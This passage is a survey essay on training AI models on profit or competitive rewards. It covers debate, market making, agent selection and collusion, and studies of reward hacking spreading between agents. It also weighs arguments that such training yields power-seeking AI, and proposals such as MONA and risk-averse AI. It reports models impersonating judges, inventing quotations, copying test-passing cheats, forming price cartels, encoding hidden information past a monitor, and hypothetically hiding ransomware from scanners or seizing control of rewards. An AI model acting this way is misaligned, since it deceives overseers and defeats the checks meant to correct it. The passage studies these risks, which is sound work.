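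A rival that can expose lies helps only if customers can tell true accusations from false ones. Suppose a false accusation against an honest seller succeeds a quarter of the time and loses the seller as many sales as a true one would, and that the two sellers split the sales evenly if each discredits the other. True accusations then have to succeed more than 40% of the time for a seller to earn more by being honest.

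### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI agents to debate each other. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. A judge who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to check the one step that the debaters disagree about. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make arguing for the true answer the best way to win.

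Irving and colleagues showed that in an idealised debate between perfect debaters, a judge who could otherwise check only short proofs could settle much harder questions, such as who wins a complicated board game if both sides play perfectly. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

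In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first evidence that training language models to debate makes judges more accurate. The models argued for answers to reading-comprehension questions, and half the time they had to defend the wrong one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, the model played two roles. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes that it was right, and Bob's was the remaining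 share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

When Alice trained without a critic, she soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob acted as the critic, her accuracy held up for much longer.

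| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The two-point gain at the peak is modest. It matters more that accuracy stayed close to the peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, which swayed the judge, and he won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept him from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without a limit like this, training on debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the problem. These are the same kind of false accusations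 as in the sellers' game, and a weaker judge believes more of them. Letting Alice reply made up for some of the damage.

The reward also overrode the instructions in the prompts. In one case, Bob was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more reward by attacking them, and by the end of training he rarely conceded. When Alice was prompted to give wrong answers, training on the judge's votes taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

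*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a judge, without training either. It compared judging with a critic to consultancy, where a single model argues for its own answer. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

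In the three successful pairs, judges accepted bad answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Accepting a bad answer does more harm in training than rejecting a good one, because it rewards bad work. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. After adding a mathematics test, the same team concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

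People may be better judges of debates than weak models are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models made no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes got worse. This is a problem for training, which needs far more judgments than people could supply.

### Market making and prover-verifier training

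Debate can end with the human judge believing whoever spoke last. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, from 2020, tries to avoid this by training one model to predict what the judge will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model then offers an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction. The first model updates its prediction, and the exchange continues.

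For example, the first model might predict that a person will end up 70% confident that a bridge design is safe. The second model points out a weak joint, which would lower the person's confidence to 40%. On similar questions later, the first model does better if it takes such flaws into account from the start. If training succeeds, its prediction already reflects every argument that could change the person's mind, as a share price is supposed to reflect what traders know.

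The prediction is then only as accurate as the person's final opinion. A false argument might persuade people more than any true one, even after they heard all the replies. The first model would then learn to predict the mistaken belief. Researchers have tested market making much less than debate. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) explores a version in which language models trade based on their estimates until the price settles.

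Prover-verifier training aims to produce work that a weaker system can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried it in 2024 on school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model acted as two provers, one helpful and one sneaky. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the process repeated. Over several rounds, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately.

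The model that wrote clearer solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. The method also needs an answer key to train the verifier, and it is harder to say whether clear but wrong solutions would remain rare on questions without one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning on a related protocol, in which an estimator evaluates the claims of competing provers. They describe misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

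### Selection by earnings

A population of agents can change through competition even if no reward updates a model's weights. For example, a company might run thousands of agents with different instructions, memories or fine-tuning, and each week copy the ones that made money and shut down the ones that lost money. Whatever traits helped agents make money would become more common.

Small advantages build up under these conditions. Suppose 1% of the agents belong to a type that multiplies 10% faster per round than the rest. After t rounds, its share of the population is

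share = 0.01 × 1.1^t / (0.01 × 1.1^t + 0.99)

| Rounds | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

With weekly rounds, the type would grow from one agent in a hundred to about half the population in eleven months. With an advantage of 1%, the same growth would take almost nine years. The calculation assumes that copies keep the trait and that the agents differ from one another, because selection has no effect among identical agents, even if a company runs thousands of them.

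Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how many copies each variant leaves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competing AI systems will meet all three conditions, because companies and armies will keep whichever systems get results and replace the rest. He expects this to favour selfish traits, including a readiness to deceive people, even if no developer wants them.

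In Andrew Critch's 2021 version, no single AI system has to be at fault. He imagines companies automating their management one after another because automated firms outcompete the others. These firms trade more and more among themselves, in ways people can't follow, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Replacing one firm's AI with a more considerate one would not help much, because a less considerate competitor would take its business. Critch is therefore worried about the competition itself, which would produce much the same result whichever agents took part.

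A few projects already make agents pay for their own computing. Automaton, open-source software that Conway Research released in early 2026, gives an agent a digital wallet and charges it for servers and access to language models. The agent switches to cheaper models as its money runs low and stops when it has none. If it earns enough, it can pay to start copies of itself. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, agents raised money by issuing cryptocurrency tokens, and successful agents produced altered offspring. Agents like these usually rent a language model from a company, so selection changes their instructions, code and memory but not the model's weights. An agent funded by tokens may survive because speculators find it amusing, so its survival is weak evidence of what would succeed in an ordinary business.

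The usual reply to these arguments is that developers choose what to copy. A company can delete a profitable agent because it lies, and Anthropic accepted weaker business results when it dropped the training that had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. In the example above, finding and deleting a little over 9% of the dishonest agents each round would cancel their 10% advantage, and a higher rate would make them die out. That isn't difficult if the dishonesty is easy to see, but deletion favours agents whose dishonesty is hard to detect. A company that deletes its best earners may also lose customers to one that keeps them. The reply is therefore fairly strong for models that a few companies train and inspect, but weak for agents that nobody supervises as long as they pay their bills.

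### Collusion between learning agents

Hendrycks and Critch worry about too much competition, but agents rewarded for profit may also stop competing. Two sellers can both earn more by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Two players in a zero-sum game can't both gain by cooperating, since whatever one wins the other loses.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program learned only from its own profit and had no way to communicate, yet they usually arrived at prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The temporary price war made undercutting unprofitable, and the programs had learned this punishment without anyone designing it into them.

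Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to charge high prices. Sara Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that agents based on GPT-4 reached high prices much sooner, without training on the market or instructions to collude. In Vending-Bench, Claude models formed cartels by email. If developers trained several such agents together and rewarded them for profit, and colluding earned more than competing, training would reinforce the collusion.

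When there are only two sellers, scoring each on its lead over the other would remove the motive to collude, but a seller would then gain by spending $1 to cost its rival $2.

Khoriaty and Riché (2026), in *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, describe another way agents that train together could affect the outcome. If several agents share an environment and some can help or obstruct the others, an agent might help only those that behave in a way it favours. Their attempts would then succeed more often, and training would strengthen that behaviour. Helping selectively might reduce the agent's own reward only slightly, so training would not discourage it much. Khoriaty and Riché call the idea speculative. Unlike a price-setting program, the agents would need to understand how their training works and care about the result.

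### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another while they work, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

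Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file with their teammates' earlier code, which a program had labelled accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those who saw only honest work, 4% did. Other models followed the same pattern to different degrees:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
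|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% in the first column is so high because the instructions in this experiment included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That statement alone was enough to start the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

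Vaid suggests that agents treat the label as permission. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But cheats still spread after being rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Agents can also see from the record that the cheat works, when no honest solution could, and this probably explains much of the remaining copying.

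Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already recorded as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the code was labelled. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

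Something similar happened in a less controlled setting at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, and other agents found the trick there while looking for good techniques. The trick spread in 27 minutes, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating but had no way to stop it.

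Incidents like this are weaker evidence that cheating spreads between agents than Vaid's experiments are, because the agents that come across a cheat may already be looking for one. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents that shared exploits on a message board would probably not have found the board unless they had already been exploring ways to cheat. Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat, so a difference in prior intentions can't explain the results.

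The weights of Vaid's agents never changed, and the effect faded quickly outside the conversation where it began. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. A new agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. The effect could last much longer if a developer collected accepted work, including the cheats, and fine-tuned the next model on it.

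## The argument that such training would produce power-seeking AI

Copying a teammate's cheat and fixing the price of drinks are limited kinds of misconduct. Some AI safety researchers expect worse from models trained to make money or beat rivals. They argue that such models would gather power nobody meant them to have and resist attempts to take it away.

Alec Harris made a version of this argument in *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* (May 2026), Ajeya Cotra in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), and Joe Carlsmith in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and several later essays. Put together, their versions have six premises:

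| | Premise | What supports it so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers will reward models for long-run success in making money or beating rivals. | A forecast, though small experiments with profit exist |
| 2 | This training will make models goal-directed. | Some evidence, mostly about behaviour within a single task |
| 3 | Power is useful for almost any goal a model might have. | Theory |
| 4 | A tendency to seek power will carry over from training to the real world. | Mixed evidence from reward hacking, otherwise a forecast |
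| 5 | Earlier imitation and approval training will not hold the tendency back. | Mixed evidence about current models, a forecast about later ones |
| 6 | Developers will not notice and correct it in time. | A forecast, with precedents on both sides |

Modest doubts about each premise add up. If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 26%. Power-seeking could also arise in some other way, so the chance that the training is safe could be lower than 74%.

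In a 2022 report, Carlsmith considers the broader question of whether power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which also requires the AI to succeed in gaining power. He first put the chance at roughly 5% and later raised it.

### Will developers reward long-run success?

Harris argues that they will, because systems that pursue results are useful. Money is the classic example of something to optimize for, and Harris adds AI research and defence against other optimizing systems.

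Competition could also undermine a decision by the leading laboratory to avoid training on long tasks, because a rival may use such training to improve its AI faster and take the lead. The leader could use its models to advise a government on how to stop everyone else from training this way. But models with little training in long-run results may give poor advice, leading to weak rules that someone may get past.

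Carlsmith sees no strong argument that AI with an unlimited time horizon would be commercially useful, and he expects many tasks to be too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. For example, a model with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. But he thinks some valuable jobs need longer horizons, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing retirement savings.

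The experiments so far have rewarded models for results over relatively short periods, such as a seven-message sale or the last month of a simulated quarter. Training that rewards models for making money over years is still a forecast.

### From long tasks to goals

Harris expects models to become more goal-directed as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the computing power and as the tasks get longer and require more general problem-solving. Length matters because a reward at the end of a task reinforces earlier actions based on what they led to. In a very short task, little follows from any action, so the reward depends mostly on the action itself.

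The usual objection is that current agents can work hard at a long task and then drop it when a user asks for something else. Carlsmith lists what a model would need before it sought power in a dangerous way. It would have to think of a power-seeking plan, choose its actions by comparing plans, and stick to the plan it chose. It would also have to care about results far enough in the future that it would have time to gain power and use it.

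Carlsmith thinks AI companies are trying to build most of these abilities anyway, because a good assistant or employee needs them. The time span of an AI's goal is harder to predict, but it may come from the task. An agent that runs a company for five years has a five-year goal, even if it would drop that goal afterwards.

The experiment with o3 supports part of this premise, since later copies acted more on what they believed a grader would reward. It did not show that the model had a goal lasting beyond the task.

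### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The third premise is instrumental convergence, a thesis made prominent by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into theorems. Their agent moves among a fixed number of states, gets a reward that depends on its current state, and always follows the best possible policy. To define what holds for "most" goals, they take any assignment of rewards and consider every way of rearranging those rewards among the states.

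Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with three exits, and only where it ends up matters. If no two of the four possible endings are equally good, there are 24 ways to rank them, and switching off is best in only six. In the other 18, the agent does better to enter the room.

The theorems cover far more complicated cases. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way. If the futures available in the first region include a copy of those in the second, with only the labels changed, then the first action is best under at least as many of the swapped assignments as the second action is. Avoiding shutdown often fits this description, because an agent that has been shut down has only one future.

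These results describe perfect agents, not trained models, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale. They conjecture, but do not prove, that perfect agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

### Criticisms of the theory

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, criticises the leading theorems, and his *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends the criticism to informal arguments. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him too, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

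Thorstad also argues that counting states leads to implausible conclusions. The "off" state in the example above could be replaced with nine harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, which the agent can never leave. Nine of the 12 possible endings would then be in this "Dreamland", as he calls it, so three quarters of the assignments would favour going there. By this reasoning, developers could make an agent safe by offering it a more varied kind of shutdown. If a clever agent would see that all nine states amount to being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

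His last objection is that what an agent would do if its values were swapped is little evidence of how the agent will actually behave. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped, but that doesn't make the person likely to rob her. Carlsmith cites a similar remark by Ben Garfinkel that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car to fail.

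These are good objections to treating a model's goals as a random draw. They are weaker if training favours harmful goals, but the theorems don't show that it does.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He models agents that have randomly generated goals and choose among branching sequences of actions and chance events. If one choice offers everything another does and more, an agent is more likely to take it. If the choice expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it and may accept some loss or risk to do so.

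Real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of them a random agent is more likely to prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two kinds of influence. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise one outcome to 50% and leave the others at about 17% each. Its choice depends on what it wants:

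| Agent's goal | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Get one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost every goal. It is much less predictive in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

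Carlsmith reached a similar view, and admits that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he compares an AI's best plan for taking power with its best harmless alternative. In simplified form, seeking power is worthwhile for the AI if

p × (gain − aversion to the means) − (1 − p) × cost of failure > value of the alternative

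where p is its chance of success. One of his examples is an employee who could steal from her company. Suppose the money is worth 10 to her, her dislike of stealing counts for 2, getting caught would cost her 20, and keeping her job is worth 1. She gains by stealing only if her chance of success is above 75%. If her dislike of stealing counted for 9 or more, she would never gain by it.

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument assumes an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. The risk of failure would then hardly matter, and the AI could look for a method it didn't object to, so even a slight preference for more power might be enough to make it try. Without that assumption, whether it would try depends on all the quantities in the formula.

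Turner himself rejects one popular use of instrumental convergence. Some researchers say the danger lies in hard tasks themselves, because most plans that would succeed at a task such as copying a human brain into a computer would also kill everyone. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (January 2026), Turner replies that a fact about most plans doesn't predict which plan an AI will pick. Whether an AI accepts a lower chance of success to stay safe depends on how it makes decisions, though the world determines how much lower that chance must be.

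A commenter objected that counting can still explain a great deal. Gas spreads evenly between two connected containers because nearly all arrangements of its particles are even, so someone who closes the door between them won't trap 55% of the gas on one side, although an ingenious machine could. The commenter said Turner's argument doesn't settle whether AI plans are like this, and didn't claim to know.

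Turner allows a weaker conjecture, that optimizing hard for success will by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans. This is a claim about training, and it is closer than his theorems to what the six-premise argument requires.

### When money is the reward

Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why a model would seek resources that nobody rewarded it for getting. With a profit-based reward, training strengthens whatever behavior brings in money, even if the model has no aim beyond the current task, so the case for the third premise doesn't depend on instrumental convergence alone.

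Profit-based and competitive rewards also weaken some of the criticisms. Thorstad argues that an agent's learning and training shape its values more than the number of possible goals does. If so, training on profit is concerning because it could lead a model to value money itself. Tarsney points out that one agent can gain power without another losing any. In his example, friends who would all defer to one another about pizza toppings each have complete power over the order. But a model that earns reward only by beating a rival gains from anything that leaves the rival with fewer good moves.

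Seeking profit is still far from disempowering humanity. Making a profit often requires spending money, and a wholesaler that hoards cash instead of restocking its empty shelves will earn less. Most shopkeepers want more money and still obey the law. A profit-based reward makes a model more likely to gather resources, but how far it would go depends on the argument's other premises.

### What simulated money might teach

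A model that gets better at running a simulated business may have learned a skill, learned to pursue whatever objective its instructions state, or come to want money. These possibilities predict different behaviour:

| Situation | Skill at business | Obedience to the stated objective | Desire for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for maximum profit, and a lie would raise it | Is as honest as before training | Lies if it thinks the objective calls for it | Lies |
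| The owner asks the model to help customers and make no profit | Uses its skill to help customers | Helps customers | Keeps looking for profit |
| A user asks for proofreading, and the model notices an unguarded way to earn money | Proofreads | Proofreads | Tries to earn the money as well |

The profits that Liu and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues measured don't show which of the three possibilities is true, because each could produce them. The dishonesty that Anthropic linked to Opus 4.7's business training suggests that the model learned more than a skill, but not that it wanted money. Training on profit alone might not distinguish obedience from a desire for money either, because both earn the same reward if every training prompt asks for maximum profit.

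A model might also want the reward rather than the money. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic case as a model that wants a high reward in the current episode. Such a model would pursue profit only when it expected profit to be rewarded. Researchers could test this as they did with o3, by training one copy to believe that the grader rewards profit and another to believe that it rewards satisfied customers.

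Models of this kind may be fairly easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that, if so, people or other AI systems trying to take power could easily win them over.

### From training to the real world

Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of task, using human judgments and automatic measures as rewards. In the laboratory, people watch Alex closely. It gets the most reward by appearing safe and helpful, and by deceiving its judges where they won't notice.

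The company then puts a huge number of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies work so fast that people lose track of what they are doing and base rewards on rough signs, such as whether profits are rising. Eventually, Alex could get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by doing what people want. Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalizing well, because it would be applying what it learned in training to a new situation. A more capable model would therefore be more dangerous.

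However, a model may not carry habits from a simulated market into a real one, where suppliers can sue and customers can call the police. Experiments on reward hacking give mixed evidence. Anthropic's model went from cheating to sabotage, but OpenAI's agents behaved far better in a setting closer to the company's public products.

In Cotra's scenario, the company also keeps training Alex on the results of its work in the real world. If a developer did the same with a sales agent, updating its weights every month on real revenue, training would directly strengthen whatever behavior worked on real customers, and that behavior would not need to carry over from a simulation.

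A model that wanted only reward may never exist, but if one did, its aims could also change after training. Redwood Research speculates that seeking reward may stop making sense to such a model once it is deployed, and that it might then reflect on its aims and adopt more ambitious ones.

### How long earlier training would hold

Harris accepts that imitation gives some protection. It seems to teach more strongly than reinforcement learning, and because it comes first, it may do more to shape a model's basic drives. Kindness also rarely interferes with the task, since a model can be good at mathematics without wanting to harm anyone. Harris still expects developers to use enough reinforcement learning to overcome this protection, but doesn't estimate how much that would take.

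The point about kindness is weaker when the reward is money, because lying to a supplier can increase profit, while a false step in a proof usually earns no reward. Training a model on profit would therefore conflict with its earlier training more often than training it on mathematics does.

Thorstad is more hopeful because language models understand moral rules far better than the simple programs in many well-known examples of misdirected goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why. But a model can understand a rule and still break it, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

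Some people argue that psychopaths should be rare among models because they are rare among humans. Cotra replies that Alex's copies would live under the near-total control of people who did not share their values, and that humans in that position wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel. This reply assumes that the copies would not share those people's values, which is part of what the argument is meant to establish.

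Cotra expects a difference because many goals would produce the same behaviour in the laboratory. A model with the goal of helping people and one with an entirely different goal could both earn high rewards by pleasing their judges. Cotra grants that the goal of helping is more likely than a random one, because it would have earned reward early in training. Imitating mostly decent people should make that goal even more likely, though nobody knows by how much.

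### Noticing and correcting the problem

Developers have already corrected some failures of this general kind, as Anthropic did with its business training and OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. They have also been slow, as when OpenAI noticed activity on its agents' message board weeks before it linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

Cotra worries that penalties for misconduct could teach a model to be patient instead of honest. Suppose a model attempts 100 clumsy thefts and 100 careful ones, and its developers detect 90% of the clumsy thefts and 10% of the careful ones, or 100 in total. If punishing those eliminates only the clumsy kind, the developers will next detect 10 thefts, a 90% drop, even though the model still attempts half as many as before.

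Penalties could also teach the model not to steal at all, and the developers would again see fewer thefts. Cotra accepts that both sides of the debate could cite this drop as support. A clear test would require giving a model a real chance to take over, which nobody could safely do. Without one, companies under pressure from rivals might prefer the optimistic interpretation.

Cotra's scenario assumes that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions against a takeover. Because these are simplifying assumptions rather than predictions, the scenario gives more support to the claim that basic precautions would fail than to the sixth premise.

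Carlsmith argues that developers may not need to give a model perfect motives if they also limit what it can do. Societies prevent theft both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. In the employee example, a stronger dislike of stealing and a lower chance of success both make theft less attractive, and neither has to be perfect. Carlsmith expects this combination to matter most for AI systems that are not yet fully superintelligent. If AI development continues unabated, he thinks it will be much harder to avoid a world in which human control depends only on AI systems choosing not to seek power or on efforts to restrain them succeeding.

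## Ways to train on outcomes without rewarding power

Developers could keep training models on results while changing what counts towards the reward, how far into the future results count, or what the model learns about its own character. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on small models and artificial tasks.

### Penalties and the chance of detection

The simplest change to a profit-based reward is to subtract a penalty whenever a monitor catches a lie or a broken rule. Suppose a lie adds G to the profit, the monitor catches it with probability d, and the penalty is P. If the model keeps the gain either way, lying lowers its average reward only if

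d × P > G

For example, a buyer saves $400 by inventing a rival offer, and the penalty for getting caught is $1,000. If the monitor catches 30% of such lies, the average penalty per lie is $300, so lying still pays $100 more than honesty and training will make it more common. If the monitor catches 50%, lying loses $100 on average and should become rarer.

A developer with a poor monitor could raise the penalty. If the monitor catches one lie in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $8,000. If it also wrongly flags one honest deal in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $10,000, because honest deals are now sometimes penalized too.

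With GRPO, even a very large penalty for lying may not work, because the algorithm divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts contain the lie and the attempts are otherwise equal. A monitor that catches 5% of lies misses all four 81% of the time, and each lie then gets an advantage of +1. When the monitor catches one, that attempt's advantage can't fall below −2.65, however large the penalty, and the three undetected lies still get about +0.38 each. Training therefore strengthens lying on average, and the developer would need better detection or a version of the algorithm without this division.

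Poor detection can also leave the most careful misconduct in place, as in Cotra's example of the thefts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware. A basic scanner would catch the malicious code, but training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so the scanner misses it. The paper compares a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A monitor that only alerts people and does not affect the reward avoids this problem, but it does not discourage misconduct by itself.

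In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision, and the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

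However, the penalty may not have caused the concealment. When a sign error turned the penalty into a reward for mentioning nationality, the model still hid it. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get past a monitor, but it is weaker evidence that penalties cause it to do so.

### Rewarding one step at a time

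Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows, so it can strengthen a step whose only use is to set up a later cheat. Farquhar and colleagues propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which credits each step only with

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what it actually leads to.

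Suppose a wholesaler's agent spends $500 buying up all the broccoli in town, which will let it extract $2,000 from its rivals next week. Ordinary training rewards the purchase with the net gain of $1,500. Under MONA, the reward is −$500 plus whatever the overseer adds for approval. An overseer who doesn't see the point of the purchase, or sees it and objects, adds nothing, so training discourages the purchase. If the overseer expected the stock to sell at a fair profit and added $800, training would encourage it. The agent can therefore still learn long-term plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer. It could not learn them if developers ignored later results altogether.

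MONA prevented the cheating in all three of the researchers' experiments:

- **Programming.** A model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. The MONA version earned less reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back.
- **Loans.** The MONA version scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.
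- **A grid game.** An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera saw the box go in. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. The MONA version pushed in one.

The lost reward in these experiments came from cheating, so nothing useful was lost. In other tasks, the loss could be large. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer would not have approved it. Silver and Sutton want to reward profit so that agents can discover strategies that human judges undervalue, and MONA loses much of that advantage. Developers can compromise by rewarding results a few steps ahead, which usually improves performance but leaves more room for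 cheating.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. If an agent lies to a supplier and gets a discount in the next reply, the lie may earn a reward immediately. The overseer has to catch it, perhaps with the help of a critic, as in debate. The overseer's approval also must not depend on results. When the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the hidden use of nationality came back.

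The language models in these experiments were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and their tasks had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future models whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

### Making AI systems risk-averse

Another approach is to make a gamble for power unattractive to a model even if it ends up with the wrong goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes paying AI systems to cooperate and training them to prefer modest, likely payments to a small or uncertain chance of enormous wealth.

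They consider an AI that has a 50% chance of seizing everything in the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If the AI is risk-neutral, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, rebelling is worth as much to it as a guaranteed half of everything. People would have to offer it more than half to make it cooperate.

The price falls dramatically if each extra dollar is worth less to the AI than the one before. Thornley and MacAskill suggest a utility function, a formula for how much the AI values having w dollars:

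u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $400 has a utility of 0.98, and owning the universe has a utility of 1. A 50% chance of owning the universe therefore has a utility of 0.5, about the same as a guaranteed $69.

The AI may also doubt that people will pay. If it gives their promise a 51% chance, a payment of x dollars is enough when

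0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires x to be a little over $393.

| The AI's attitude to resources | Offer needed if it is sure of payment | Offer needed if it thinks payment 51% likely |
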